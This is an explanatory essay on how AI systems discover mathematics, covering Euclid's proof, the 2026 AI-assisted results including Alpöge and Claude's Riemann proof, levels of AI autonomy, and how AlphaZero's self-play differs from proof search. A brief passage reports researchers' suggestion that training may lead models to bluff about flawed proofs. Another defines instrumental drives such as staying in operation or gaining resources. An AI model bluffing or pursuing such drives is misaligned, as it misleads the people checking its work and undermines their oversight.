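# What an AI system needs in order to discover mathematics

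## What is mathematical discovery, and what would it mean for an AI to do it?

Mathematical discovery is finding mathematics that nobody knew before: an object, a proof, a good question, or a body of ideas that makes old questions easier. For most of history only people did it. *AI for Mathematics* (Ju and Dong, 2026) traces the use of machines back to the 1950s, when Martin Davis programmed a computer to decide whether statements in a simple form of arithmetic were true, and Newell, Simon and Shaw built the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems of symbolic logic. These programs applied fixed rules, and soon there were too many possible chains of reasoning for them to search. Systems that learn from data have since gone much further. In May 2026 one of them refuted a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946, and in November a mathematician working with another such system released a computer-checked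 proof of the Riemann hypothesis. How far a machine made these discoveries depends on what counts as discovery and on who did which part of the work.

### Euclid's proof and the basic terms

A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that has no divisors except 1 and itself. The first few are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Primes become less common as numbers grow. There are 25 below 100 but only 16 between 1,000 and 1,100. This pattern alone doesn't show whether they eventually run out. A conjecture is a precise statement that people believe or suspect is true but have not proved. "The primes never run out" was at best a conjecture until somebody proved it, and Euclid gave a proof in about 300 BC.

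In modern notation it goes as follows. Take any finite list of primes p₁, p₂, …, pᵣ, multiply them together and add 1:

N = p₁ × p₂ × … × pᵣ + 1

Some prime q divides N (q may be N itself). This q cannot be on the list, because N is one more than the product of the listed primes, so dividing N by any of them leaves a remainder of 1. The list is therefore missing a prime. The same argument works for any finite list, so no finite list contains every prime.

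Euclid's proof, in the English version on Clark University's site, uses just three primes, A, B and C, to stand for any number of primes. He concludes that primes are "more than any assigned multitude". According to PrimePages' *Euclid's Proof of the Infinitude of Primes (c. 300 BC)*, he could not have written "infinitely many" because the Greeks thought of a line as something one can always extend, not as already infinite.

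Euclid's argument is a proof, a chain of steps that each follow from definitions and established facts and together establish the claim in every case. The number N is a construction, a specific object that Euclid built because its existence makes the claim true.

N itself is not always prime, though a hasty reader might also conclude from the argument that it is. Starting with 2 and adding the next prime to the list each time gives the primes 3, 7, 31, 211 and 2,311. But the next case is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 = 30,031, which equals 59 × 509, as a University of Cambridge page shows. This is a counterexample, a single object that refutes a general claim however many other cases agree with it. Euclid's proof still holds, because 59 and 509 are both primes that were not on the list.

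The definition of a prime came before all of this. People choose definitions rather than prove them, and a good definition picks out things we can say a lot about.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Euclid's theorem gives no idea how many primes there are below a million, or below any other limit. In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann tied that question to the zeta function, which for suitable s is the infinite sum

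ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Here s is a complex number x + iy, with real part x and imaginary part y. The sum has a finite value when the real part of s is greater than 1, and there is exactly one smooth way to extend the function to every other s except s = 1. A zero is a value of s where the extended function equals 0. The zeros at the negative even integers −2, −4, −6 and so on are called trivial. The Riemann hypothesis is that every other zero has real part exactly 1/2, so they all lie on one vertical line in the plane of complex numbers. The generalized Riemann hypothesis is the corresponding claim about a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

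The positions of the zeros control how far the true count of primes can stray from the usual estimates. Computers had found enormous numbers of zeros on the line, but that is the same kind of evidence as 3, 7, 31, 211, 2,311. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released the November proof after working with Claude, the company's AI model. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that two organisations behind the checking software certified the proof a day later, and that the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize.

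### Four kinds of discovery

It is easy to produce new mathematics if it only has to be new. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, give a deliberately silly example in which one begins with k true statements and, at each step, joins every pair with the word "and". The number of statements grows roughly as k, k², k⁴, k⁸. Ten statements become about 10¹⁶ after four steps, all true but none interesting. They therefore count a theorem as new only if it is not easily provable from what is already known.

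The French mathematician Henri Poincaré made a similar point more than a century earlier. In a passage that Bayesian Spectacles' *Henri Poincaré* reproduces, he wrote that anyone can combine known mathematical entities, but most combinations are without interest: "Invention is discernment, choice." In lines that The Marginalian (2012) quotes, he then corrected the word "choice", because it suggests a buyer looking over samples one by one, and a lifetime would be too short to look at them all. The sterile combinations, he says, never enter the inventor's mind. If that is right, most of the selecting happens before there is anything to test. A machine would also have to favour promising ideas from the start, because producing combinations blindly and filtering them afterwards would take an impossible amount of computing.

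No single quality makes an idea promising. The mathematician Terence Tao lists twenty-one qualities in *What is good mathematics?*. By "useful" he means a lemma (a helper result) or method that later work will use repeatedly, and by "creative" he means a radically new technique or viewpoint. Euclid's theorem shows that a result can have one such quality and lack another. Nothing later in the *Elements* uses it, but the study of how the primes are spread out begins there.

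Mathematical discoveries can be sorted into four kinds: finding an object, proving or refuting a stated conjecture, posing a new conjecture, and building a theory. Tao's case study contains all four. It concerns arithmetic progressions, which are sequences of evenly spaced numbers such as 5, 11, 17, 23, 29. Van der Waerden's theorem states that if one colours all the whole numbers with finitely many colours, some colour contains arbitrarily long progressions.

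Erdős and Paul Turán posed a new conjecture. They suspected that colouring did not matter, and that any set containing a positive share of the whole numbers must contain arithmetic progressions of every length. A conjecture is new when nobody has asked the question before and the answer does not follow easily from known results. It is useful if it leads to further work, even if it turns out to be false.

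The first progress came from finding objects. Felix Behrend constructed a fairly dense set of numbers with no three evenly spaced. Novelty is easiest to judge for objects, since either somebody already had one with the required property or nobody did. Behrend's set refuted the boldest of the Erdős–Turán conjectures and showed that a whole class of elementary methods could never prove the others. An object that refutes a conjecture belongs to two of the four kinds at once. Another example is the AI result of May 2026, which Quanta Magazine (2026) describes as a counterexample to Erdős's "unit distance" conjecture.

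Klaus Roth proved the main conjecture for progressions of length three, and Endre Szemerédi eventually proved it for every length. A proof is "new" if the statement was still open, which is harder to establish than it sounds. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind AI system working on problems that a public database listed as open. One of them, posed in 1980, turned out to be nearly identical to a question from a 2012 selection test for China's school olympiad team. The method of a proof is often more useful than learning whether the statement is true. While proving the conjecture, Szemerédi proved his regularity lemma, which shows that any very large network can be approximated by a much simpler model, and mathematicians have since applied it to many unrelated problems.

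Hillel Furstenberg then proved Szemerédi's theorem again. The result was already known, but his proof introduced a way to translate between sets of numbers and dynamical systems (systems that change over time by a fixed rule). Under this translation, a long progression corresponds to a system returning repeatedly to near where it started. This is theory building, which means inventing definitions and general results that make many problems easier to state or solve. The novelty is in the concepts, and their usefulness is judged by how much else they make provable. Furstenberg and others went on to derive a series of further theorems, many of which had no known elementary proof when Tao wrote. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, gives theory building at least as much weight as problem solving, although a count of solved problems doesn't measure it.

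### The systems

A language model is a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable numbers, trained to predict text. Developers then train it further to reason through problems in writing and to use tools. Much of this later stage is reinforcement learning, in which behaviour that earns a reward becomes more likely. Reinforcement learning predates its use on language models and does not require them. In an early mathematical application that Ju and Dong review, a program wrote each graph (a set of points, some joined by lines) as a string of 0s and 1s, and learned to produce strings that came closer and closer to disproving a conjecture.

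A model that answers once and stops is of limited use in research. An agent works on a task over many steps, choosing actions such as running code or searching the literature and responding to the results. In Aletheia, an agent built by Feng and colleagues, one part writes a solution, a second checks it for faults, and a third revises it. This repeats until the checker approves the solution or the allowed attempts run out. All three parts use the same family of language model, but the cycle still helps because, as Feng and colleagues found, the model could recognise flaws that it had missed while writing. They suggest that training may encourage the model to bluff, or that a long train of thought may make a wrong answer look better supported than it is.

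Even so, such a checker can be wrong. A formal proof removes much of the doubt, because it is written in a language so exact that a program, called a proof assistant, can check every step. Lean is the proof assistant in most of the cases here, and Mathlib is its shared library of definitions and theorems. A formal version of Euclid's theorem could state that for every whole number n there is a prime p with p ≥ n. The proof would have to spell out the remainder argument down to the rules of arithmetic, or cite Mathlib for them. Writing this by hand is slow, so developers have turned to autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical writing into formal statements and proofs. Once the proof assistant accepts a proof, whether a person or an AI wrote it, its correctness, in Tao's words, "no longer depends on the reputation or the diligence of its author".

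### Degrees of autonomy

"An AI proved it" can describe very different divisions of labour, depending on who chose the problem, who supplied the approach, who found the decisive step, and who checked the result.

Two papers from August 2026 differ in who supplied the approach, the AI or the human author. In *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics*, Claude generated the ideas, the proofs and the checking code. The human author picked the problems, decided when to abandon one, ran all the computations and caught a substantial number of errors. For *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps*, which settles how quickly a certain random process mixes thoroughly, the author supplied the problem, the source papers, the target and the strategy. OpenAI's Codex explored routes to the proof and searched for counterexamples to the intermediate steps,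 and some of those steps failed. The paper treats agreement among AI agents as a reason to look further, not as proof.

A discovery can depend on both the mathematician and the AI system. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes how the mathematician Marc Lackenby gave a system of that name an open question about finite groups from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of unsolved problems. The system assigned one group of agents to prove the statement and another to disprove it. It returned an argument that its own reviewer had marked as wrong. Lackenby saw how to repair the argument, and the system then wrote out a complete proof.

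Feng and colleagues sort results into three levels by how much the AI contributed. At level H, the core mathematics is human and the AI's part is minor; at level C, both contribute something essential; at level A, the core content comes from the AI with no essential human intervention. They rate significance separately, from 0 (negligible novelty) to 4 (a landmark breakthrough). Four of their solutions to Erdős problems were graded A0, meaning fully autonomous but of negligible novelty.

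Level A is less than it may sound, however, because it covers a paper for which people posed the original questions. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) uses a stricter scale, from 0 to 5, on which a system reaches the top only if it can identify important problems and create new concepts by itself. Barkeshli and colleagues set similar criteria. Their ideal agent proposes its own definitions and theorems, picks out a few as discoveries, explains why it chose them, and builds on them in the next round, repeating the process indefinitely. The same proof could place a system at the top of one scale and well below the top of another, so there is good reason to answer the four questions separately rather than rely on a level.

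The four answers leave out some contributors. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) also counts the company that trained the model and the people who work through a solution, write it up and explain it to other mathematicians.

### Goals and drives

Three terms from the theory of intelligent agents describe what a system pursues, as distinct from its autonomy, which is how much it does without help. A final goal is something the system pursues for its own sake, such as a proof of a given theorem. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with something else, such as more computing time for the search. An instrumental drive is a tendency to pursue goals that are useful for almost any task, such as staying in operation or gaining resources. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share the same instrumental goals. None of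 these terms implies feeling or awareness, so a chess program that captures a rook on the way to checkmate has an instrumental goal whether or not it wants anything.

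## What mathematics have AI systems discovered so far?

Between May and November 2026, AI systems found counterexamples to two old conjectures, produced an object that geometers had sought since 1947, and played a central part in settling two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. These successes are a selected sample, because companies publicise the problems their models solve and seldom list the failures. They give a fair idea of what the systems can do at their best, but not of how often they succeed. The share of the work done by people varies widely between cases.

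### The unit distance conjecture

How many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart? If the points are in a row with gaps of 1, there are n − 1 such pairs. A square grid with spacing 1 has about 2n, because most points have four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair contains two points.

A finer grid gives more pairs. With a spacing of 1/5, two points are one unit apart when the number of steps across, a, and the number of steps up, b, satisfy a² + b² = 25. Because 25 = 5² + 0² = 3² + 4², every point away from the edge has 12 neighbours at distance 1, which makes about 6n pairs. Some larger numbers are sums of two squares in many more ways, so the number of neighbours keeps rising as the grid grows, though very slowly. Erdős used this idea in 1946 and conjectured that no arrangement does much better. Specifically, he conjectured that for any ε > 0, n points have fewer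 than n^(1+ε) unit distances once n is large enough. The best upper limit anyone had proved was far higher, a constant times n^(4/3).

This conjecture concerns how the number of unit distances grows with the number of points, n, so no single arrangement of points can refute it. A counterexample has to be an infinite family of larger and larger arrangements, with a proof that the number of unit distances exceeds n^(1+δ) for some fixed δ > 0. OpenAI announced on 20 May that a language model had refuted the conjecture. The newsletter Understanding AI describes this as the first time a language model resolved a somewhat famous problem.

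The mathematician Will Sawin then improved the construction, and others followed it up with work on the sum-product conjecture, another problem that Erdős helped to pose. He and Szemerédi conjectured that any set of n whole numbers has close to n² different pairwise sums or close to n² different pairwise products. The numbers from 1 to 10, for example, have only 19 different sums but 42 different products.

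OpenAI credits the model with the refutation. That would fit level A on Feng and colleagues' scale if nobody steered the model towards the answer. A person had posed the question eighty years earlier.

### The Jacobian conjecture

In July an AI system refuted the Jacobian conjecture, which is about polynomial maps. These maps turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks area near each point. The conjecture states that whenever this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map will undo the first. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has a determinant of 1 everywhere. Because y doesn't change, subtracting y² from the first number gives back x.

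On 19 July Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who later released the Riemann proof, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find a map for which this fails. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested the problem, and that several independent mathematicians have since verified the answer. A counterexample of this type is fairly easy to check. One computes the determinant, then looks for two different inputs that the map sends to the same output, since such a map has no inverse.

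Alpöge announced the result the same day and thanked the model for working while he watched the World Cup final. If that account is accurate, the model needed very little steering, and people mainly supplied the problem and checked the result.

### A complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere

The surface of a ball is a two-dimensional sphere, and mathematicians have known since the 1850s how to label its points with complex numbers. One set of labels cannot cover the whole surface, so they use two. The first gives every point except the north pole a number z, and the second gives every point except the south pole a number w. Wherever both labels apply, w = 1/z, so one can pass smoothly from one set to the other. A sphere with a consistent system of labels like this has a complex structure.

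A complex structure on a six-dimensional sphere would describe each point with three complex numbers. In 1947 the mathematician Heinz Hopf asked which even-dimensional spheres have a complex structure, and showed that those of dimension four and eight do not. By 1951 others had ruled out dimensions ten and above, which left only dimension six undecided. In *Transformation*, a column for Quanta Magazine, Kakaes suggests that mathematicians struggled with this case partly because an influential 1996 paper asserted that the structure could not exist.

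Alpöge announced on 23 August that it exists, and posted a paper of nearly 100 pages he had produced with Claude. The Stanford geometer Mohammed Abouzaid found the paper so poorly written that he expected checking it to take a while, and Alpöge accepted the criticism. Philip Engel of the University of Illinois in Chicago then wrote a clearer account, and did enough computations to convince himself that the result is true. Boris Alexeev, who works at OpenAI, formally proved a version of the statement.

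As of September, the experts Kakaes spoke to thought the result was probably correct and the 1996 paper wrong, but they expected a consensus to take time. Abouzaid cautioned that people had only begun to work out how Alpöge's proof relates to the formal one. A formal proof of a version of the statement is strong evidence that the structure exists, even if Alpöge's own argument needs repairs.

Kakaes and Engel both credit the AI with finding the object. That suggests level A for the discovery, with people doing most of the work to make it intelligible.

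### The Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves. If u is the fluid's velocity at each point and p its pressure, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f,  ∇·u = 0

The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The right side gives the causes of that acceleration, which are pressure differences, friction within the fluid (whose strength is the viscosity ν), and any outside force f. The second equation means the fluid cannot be compressed. The Millennium problem is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down after a finite time, for instance by reaching infinite speed at some point. Mathematicians call such a breakdown a blow-up or a singularity.

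The Clay Institute's official problem statement allows a proof of breakdown with an outside force, as long as the force is smooth, because a rough force could put much of the singularity into the fluid directly. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years constructing blow-ups with rough forces in related equations. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, with extensive help from language models, extended their programme to smooth forces. In August they found a singularity in the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations with the viscosity set to zero. Viscosity tends to smooth out sharp motion, so it was the remaining obstacle to solving the prize problem.

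OpenAI was the first to announce a blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations with a smooth force. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that people at OpenAI read a cryptic post by Alpöge on 31 August as a sign that Anthropic had solved a Millennium problem. On 1 September OpenAI set a powerful model to work on a range of mathematical problems, using millions of dollars' worth of computing, and announced the blow-up a week later. Kakaes reports that about 10,000 agents had worked on it under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

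Alpöge and Buckmaster posted their own papers the same day, and a dispute over credit followed. Buckmaster alleged that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Hindustan Times reported that Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a solution that Understanding AI describes as stronger than OpenAI's, though the Riemann proof, released the same day, drew most of the attention.

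This case is harder to place on the scale than the Jacobian one. The agents found a proof within days, and nobody has suggested that people wrote it for them. But OpenAI's staff picked the problem and directed the agents, and Kakaes writes that a long research programme made the result possible. Someone who counts only the last step will call this an AI discovery, but anyone who considers where the approach came from will give much of the credit to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Level C, for shared work, seems the better description.

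### OpenAI's release of October

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results in the release, which mathematicians now call "The Drop". About a third of the results came with formal proofs, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Specialists need to check the rest in the ordinary way, and they had never faced so many claims in one day.

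The release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which states that no zero of the zeta function has real part greater than some fixed number θ below 1. Mathematicians already knew that every zero has real part less than 1, but they could not rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. The result implies that the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes up to X grows no faster than roughly X^θ. The full Riemann hypothesis is stronger because it lowers θ to 1/2, the smallest possible value.

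In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating called this result a "colossal shock" and said he had never expected to see it proved in his lifetime. But researchers who examined the 199-page AI-generated paper recognised many of its ideas. Keating thinks that people had toyed with these ideas but lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put them together. On his reading, the model discovered a new proof largely by combining known methods, further than anyone had before.

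Hundreds of results appeared together, so a mathematician is unlikely to have guided each one closely, and many of them probably belong near level A. How many of them matter is a separate question. We also can't calculate a success rate from the 722 manuscripts without knowing how many problems the model tried.

### Six weeks on the Riemann hypothesis

After graduating from Harvard in 2014, Alpöge told an interviewer that his dream was to prove the Riemann hypothesis. He then took a doctorate in number theory at Princeton and joined Anthropic in 2024. Claude had failed to settle the hypothesis when asked earlier, but Anthropic reported in August that the attempt produced a new result about the zeros of the zeta function.

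The successful attempt took about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge's four-page note of 20 November contains a timeline that he says Claude compiled. Its first entry, for 6 October, the day of OpenAI's release, is the "Stepanov determinant". In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi takes this to be one of the results OpenAI announced that day. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that around 20 October the pair were trying several approaches, including one through the distribution of the primes, and that on 15 November they combined a number of methods and broke through. The timeline's last entry, for 16 November, is "GRH", for the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

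Alpöge wrote to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, late on 15 November to ask whether he could announce the result. Anthropic was days from going public, and Alpöge released the proof the day after trading began. In the note, he called the timing "horrible" and rejected what he described as the cynical view of it.

### What Alpöge steered and what Claude supplied

The starting point was an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. It proves a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis for function fields, a setting in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. There the task comes down to counting the points on a curve, and Stepanov's method uses a simple fact about polynomials. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, even if one counts repeated zeros as many times as they occur. (The polynomial (x − 2)³ has degree 3 and a single zero, at x = 2, which occurs three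 times.) Suppose there are N points, and one can build a non-zero polynomial of degree D that has a zero at each of them, repeated at least m times. Then

m × N ≤ D, so N ≤ D/m

The limit on N gets tighter the more often the zeros repeat. The number of times a zero repeats is called its multiplicity. Mathematicians usually detect repeated zeros by differentiating the polynomial, because the derivative is also zero at those points.

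Whole numbers have no derivative, so the method does not carry over directly. Alpöge writes that he had seen two different ideas work together in a much simplified version of the problem, and that one of them was already new. He set Claude to combining them and steered it to a situation in the real problem that resembled the simplified one. He and Claude then looked at theta lifts as a replacement for multiplicity. A theta lift converts one automorphic form, a highly symmetric function, into another with different symmetries. The plan was to apply many of these lifts in a chain, with each replacing one repetition of a zero.

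The next step was to choose the length of the chain. The argument bounds a sum that adds log p for every power of a prime p up to X. For X = 10, those powers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and the sum is about 7.8. In general the sum stays close to X, and the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the difference is never much larger than √X. Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts, which is about a thousand when X is a million. Alpöge expected this line to make his colleagues "fall out of their chairs", and he adds that there were tens of such moments.

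Press accounts disagree about who found the chain of theta lifts. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026) credits Claude, whereas Hindustan Times reports that Alpöge found the chain and Claude worked out its length. In the passage that thezvi reproduces, Alpöge writes that ideas from the toy setting "led us" to examine chains, and he credits Claude by name only with the length. The most natural reading is that the chain came out of the collaboration and Claude worked out its length.

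Claude's share of the work grew over time. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and he admits to limited mastery of some of the mathematics, particularly higher-rank automorphic forms. He also warns in a footnote that his description of Claude's part, which he drew from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense".

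Almost everything known about this division of labour comes from Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude. He has not released his prompts or his computing budget, so outsiders cannot tell how many suggestions he rejected or how often he redirected Claude. By his account, he chose the problem and the setting and supplied the central analogy, while Claude contributed steps that he had not foreseen and in places could not fully follow. That would put the proof at level C. Steven Strogatz of Cornell compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse" in a press report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*

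### Confirmation, scope and reception

Datta's *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (2026) reports that Alpöge published the proof only as Lean code, and that one team has since compressed it from about 17 million lines to some 76,000. On 21 November, after volunteers had spent a day running the proof through several independent checkers, the Lean and Mathlib communities said in a joint statement that they had "full confidence" in it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reproduces their certificate, which covers both the statement and the proof.

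The joint certificate is for the original hypothesis, about the zeta function. Alpöge's code also proves the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. One of these is

L(s) = 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + 1/9ˢ − …

One Dirichlet L-function gives a plus sign to numbers that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and a minus sign to those that leave 3. Its zeros therefore control how evenly the primes are split between the first group (which includes 5, 13 and 17) and the second (which includes 3, 7 and 11). Other Dirichlet L-functions do the same for division by other numbers. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT also checked this part of the proof, and that it covers Dirichlet L-functions but not the broader families of L-functions for which mathematicians make similar conjectures. Alpöge expects to prove one such extension,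 the extended Riemann hypothesis, "with more time".

The proof also turns many conditional results into theorems. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion whole numbers, and the standard formula misses that figure by only 38,262. The Riemann hypothesis guarantees that the formula stays accurate beyond the range where computers can count primes, where it might in principle have failed. Mathematicians had already used the hypothesis to derive a limit on the formula's error when counting primes up to any large number X. The limit is about 1.1 million at a trillion and grows only slightly faster than the square root of X. Many other papers assume the hypothesis or its generalized version, which Keating considers "vastly more important".

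Few people had expected any of this so soon. A week before the announcement, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had put the date at 2035, and in October Tao had suggested that people and AI together might manage it by about 2050. thezvi argues that the result also answers a doubt about the earlier successes, that AI systems might be solving famous problems that happened to be easy for them. People had singled out the Riemann hypothesis as a test decades in advance, so nobody chose it afterwards to make AI look good. This is a good reply to the worry about which problems count, but we still don't know how many attempts failed. There was at least one, since Claude had already tried that summer.

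Experts disagree more about what kind of achievement the proof is than about whether it is correct. Keating's first impression was that it uses "completely different ingredients" from OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof. James Maynard, also at Oxford, thinks it is too early to tell how much the proof builds new theory and how much it relies on existing techniques. Others objected to how Alpöge released it. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal called the note messy and wanted a better explanation before publication, according to Omni's *AI-chefen*, which summarises a report in Nature. Brian Conrad of Stanford thought it "completely outrageous" to publish a proof that its author did not fully understand.

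### Masullo's manuscript and the Clay prize

On the same day, Conrad's former doctoral student Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released his own unfinished proof, which he had been working on for almost twelve years. The manuscript is about 940 pages long and takes an entirely different approach. Masullo used no AI on it, partly because he feared that a model might reproduce his ideas without crediting him.

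Conrad considers the proof credible and without major gaps, but Masullo says the paper is not fit for submission. He had shown it to other mathematicians months earlier, and Datta reports that Alpöge's announcement prompted him to make it public despite gaps in the logic. Nobody has formalized the proof, so for now his claim has much weaker support than Alpöge's. If the proof is correct, a person working without AI will have proved nearly the same theorem at about the same time.

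The Clay Institute has not accepted either proof, and its website still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reports that Martin Bridson, the institute's president, told the BBC that the prize rules were written "in a pre-AI era" and that discussions were continuing. Under those rules, a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. International Business Times reported in December that no journal had published a complete, human-readable account of Alpöge's proof. Unless the institute changes its rules, it cannot award the prize before the end of 2028.

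## How does finding mathematics differ from playing chess?

A chess program always chooses from a short list of moves in a game that must end, while a program looking for a proof has no such list and may search forever. The two tasks also have similarities. Both require finding a sequence of permitted steps towards a known goal, and there are far too many possible sequences to try them all. The methods that mastered chess were later used in programs that prove theorems.

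### Chess as a computational problem

The rules of chess determine which moves are legal in every position. White has 20 legal moves at the start, and a typical position later in the game has about 35. Rules on repeated positions and on long stretches without a capture or pawn move keep games from going on forever, and every game ends in a win, a draw or a loss.

Chess is difficult because a game can continue in so many ways. If each player has 35 moves to choose from, the next two moves (one by each side) can go 35² = 1,225 ways. The next four can go about 1.5 million ways, and the next six about 1.8 billion. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of possible positions at about 10⁴⁷. No computer can examine that many, so a program has to stop looking ahead at some point and estimate who is winning.

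### Deep Blue's tree search

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue used a tree search. The current position is the root of the tree, each legal move leads to a new position, each reply leads to another, and so on down to some depth. At the bottom, an evaluation function gives each position a score:

score = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + …

Each φ measures one feature of the position, such as the difference in pieces or the safety of the king, and each w is the weight the program gives that feature. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes this design in detail for Stockfish, a leading chess program, and notes that Deep Blue's was very similar. Human experts devised the features, and the programmers tuned the weights partly by hand.

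The program then works back up the tree. On Black's turns, it assumes that Black will choose the move with the lowest score for White, and on White's turns, it chooses the move with the highest. Each move's score is therefore the score after the opponent's best reply.

A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning saves much of the work. Suppose White is choosing between two moves, and Black's best reply to the first leaves White one point ahead. The program turns to the second move and soon finds a reply that leaves White three points behind. It can skip Black's other replies, because this one already makes the second move worse than the first. This pruning never changes the answer. Programs such as Stockfish also use rules of thumb to look further along promising lines and cut others short, which is riskier.

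People call this approach brute force because its strength comes mainly from examining an enormous number of positions and judging each one fairly simply. In tests by Silver and colleagues, Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second.

### AlphaZero's loop

DeepMind's AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues introduced, replaced the hand-made evaluation with a neural network. The network started with random numbers, and AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, or self-play. Its developers gave it no chess knowledge except the rules.

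The network takes a position and outputs a probability p for each move and a number v between −1 and 1 that estimates the result of the game. It assigns probabilities to 4,672 moves, since there are 64 squares from which to pick up a piece and 73 ways to move it. The program sets the probability of every illegal move to zero.

The second component is a tree search, which in training ran 800 simulations for each move. A simulation starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree. It favours moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good positions, or that earlier simulations have seldom tried. When it reaches a position new to the tree, the network estimates the result from there, and the program includes that estimate in the average for every move along the way. By the end, most of the simulations have usually gone to the strongest moves. The share of simulations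 that each move received gives a second set of probabilities, π.

The program chooses moves for both sides in this way until the game ends with a result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

together with a small term that keeps the network's numbers from growing too large. The first part measures how wrong the forecast was. If the network gave v = 0.2 for a player who went on to win, the error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second part adds up π log p over all the moves, and is smallest when p matches π. The search has looked ahead and the network has not, so π is usually the better guide. As the network comes to match it, choices that used to need 800 simulations come straight from the network, and the next round of searching starts from a stronger position.

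Self-play also provides a suitable opponent. A beginner who loses every game to a champion learns little from the results. AlphaZero plays against itself, so its opponent is always equally strong, even as AlphaZero improves.

AlphaZero trained on chess for nine hours and 44 million games, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games and another 64 to adjust the network. It overtook Stockfish after four hours. In a 100-game match, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined only 80,000 positions a second, roughly one for every 900 that Stockfish examined, but more than made up for the smaller search by evaluating each position better.

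### Euclid's proof as a game

A proof can be treated as a game. The position is everything established so far together with whatever remains to be proved, a move is one step of reasoning, and the player wins when nothing remains to be proved. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) compares formal proof to a single-player game in a perfectly simulated environment. The proof assistant enforces the rules by rejecting any illegal step.

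Mathematics even has something like an opponent. A proof that splits into cases has to work in every case, just as a chess plan has to work against every reply. A proof about all whole numbers fails if it doesn't work for the odd ones, however elegantly it handles the even ones.

Finding mathematics differs from playing chess at the step where Euclid built his new number. In the formal version of his theorem, the player receives a whole number n and must name a prime p with p ≥ n. The rules allow any expression that stands for a whole number. One winning choice is the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! means 1 × 2 × 3 × … × n. By Euclid's remainder argument, none of the numbers from 2 to n divides n! + 1, so its smallest prime factor is larger than n. When n is 4, n! + 1 is 25 and the prime is 5. When n is 6, n! + 1 is 721, which equals 7 × 103, and the prime is 7.

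More obvious ways to choose a prime larger than n fail. The smallest prime factor of n + 1 is only 2 when n is 5, and the smallest prime factor of n! is always 2 when n is at least 2. Besides Euclid's choice, the smallest prime factor of n! − 1 also works when n is 3 or more. Many choices work and infinitely many fail, and the problem doesn't come with a list of either.

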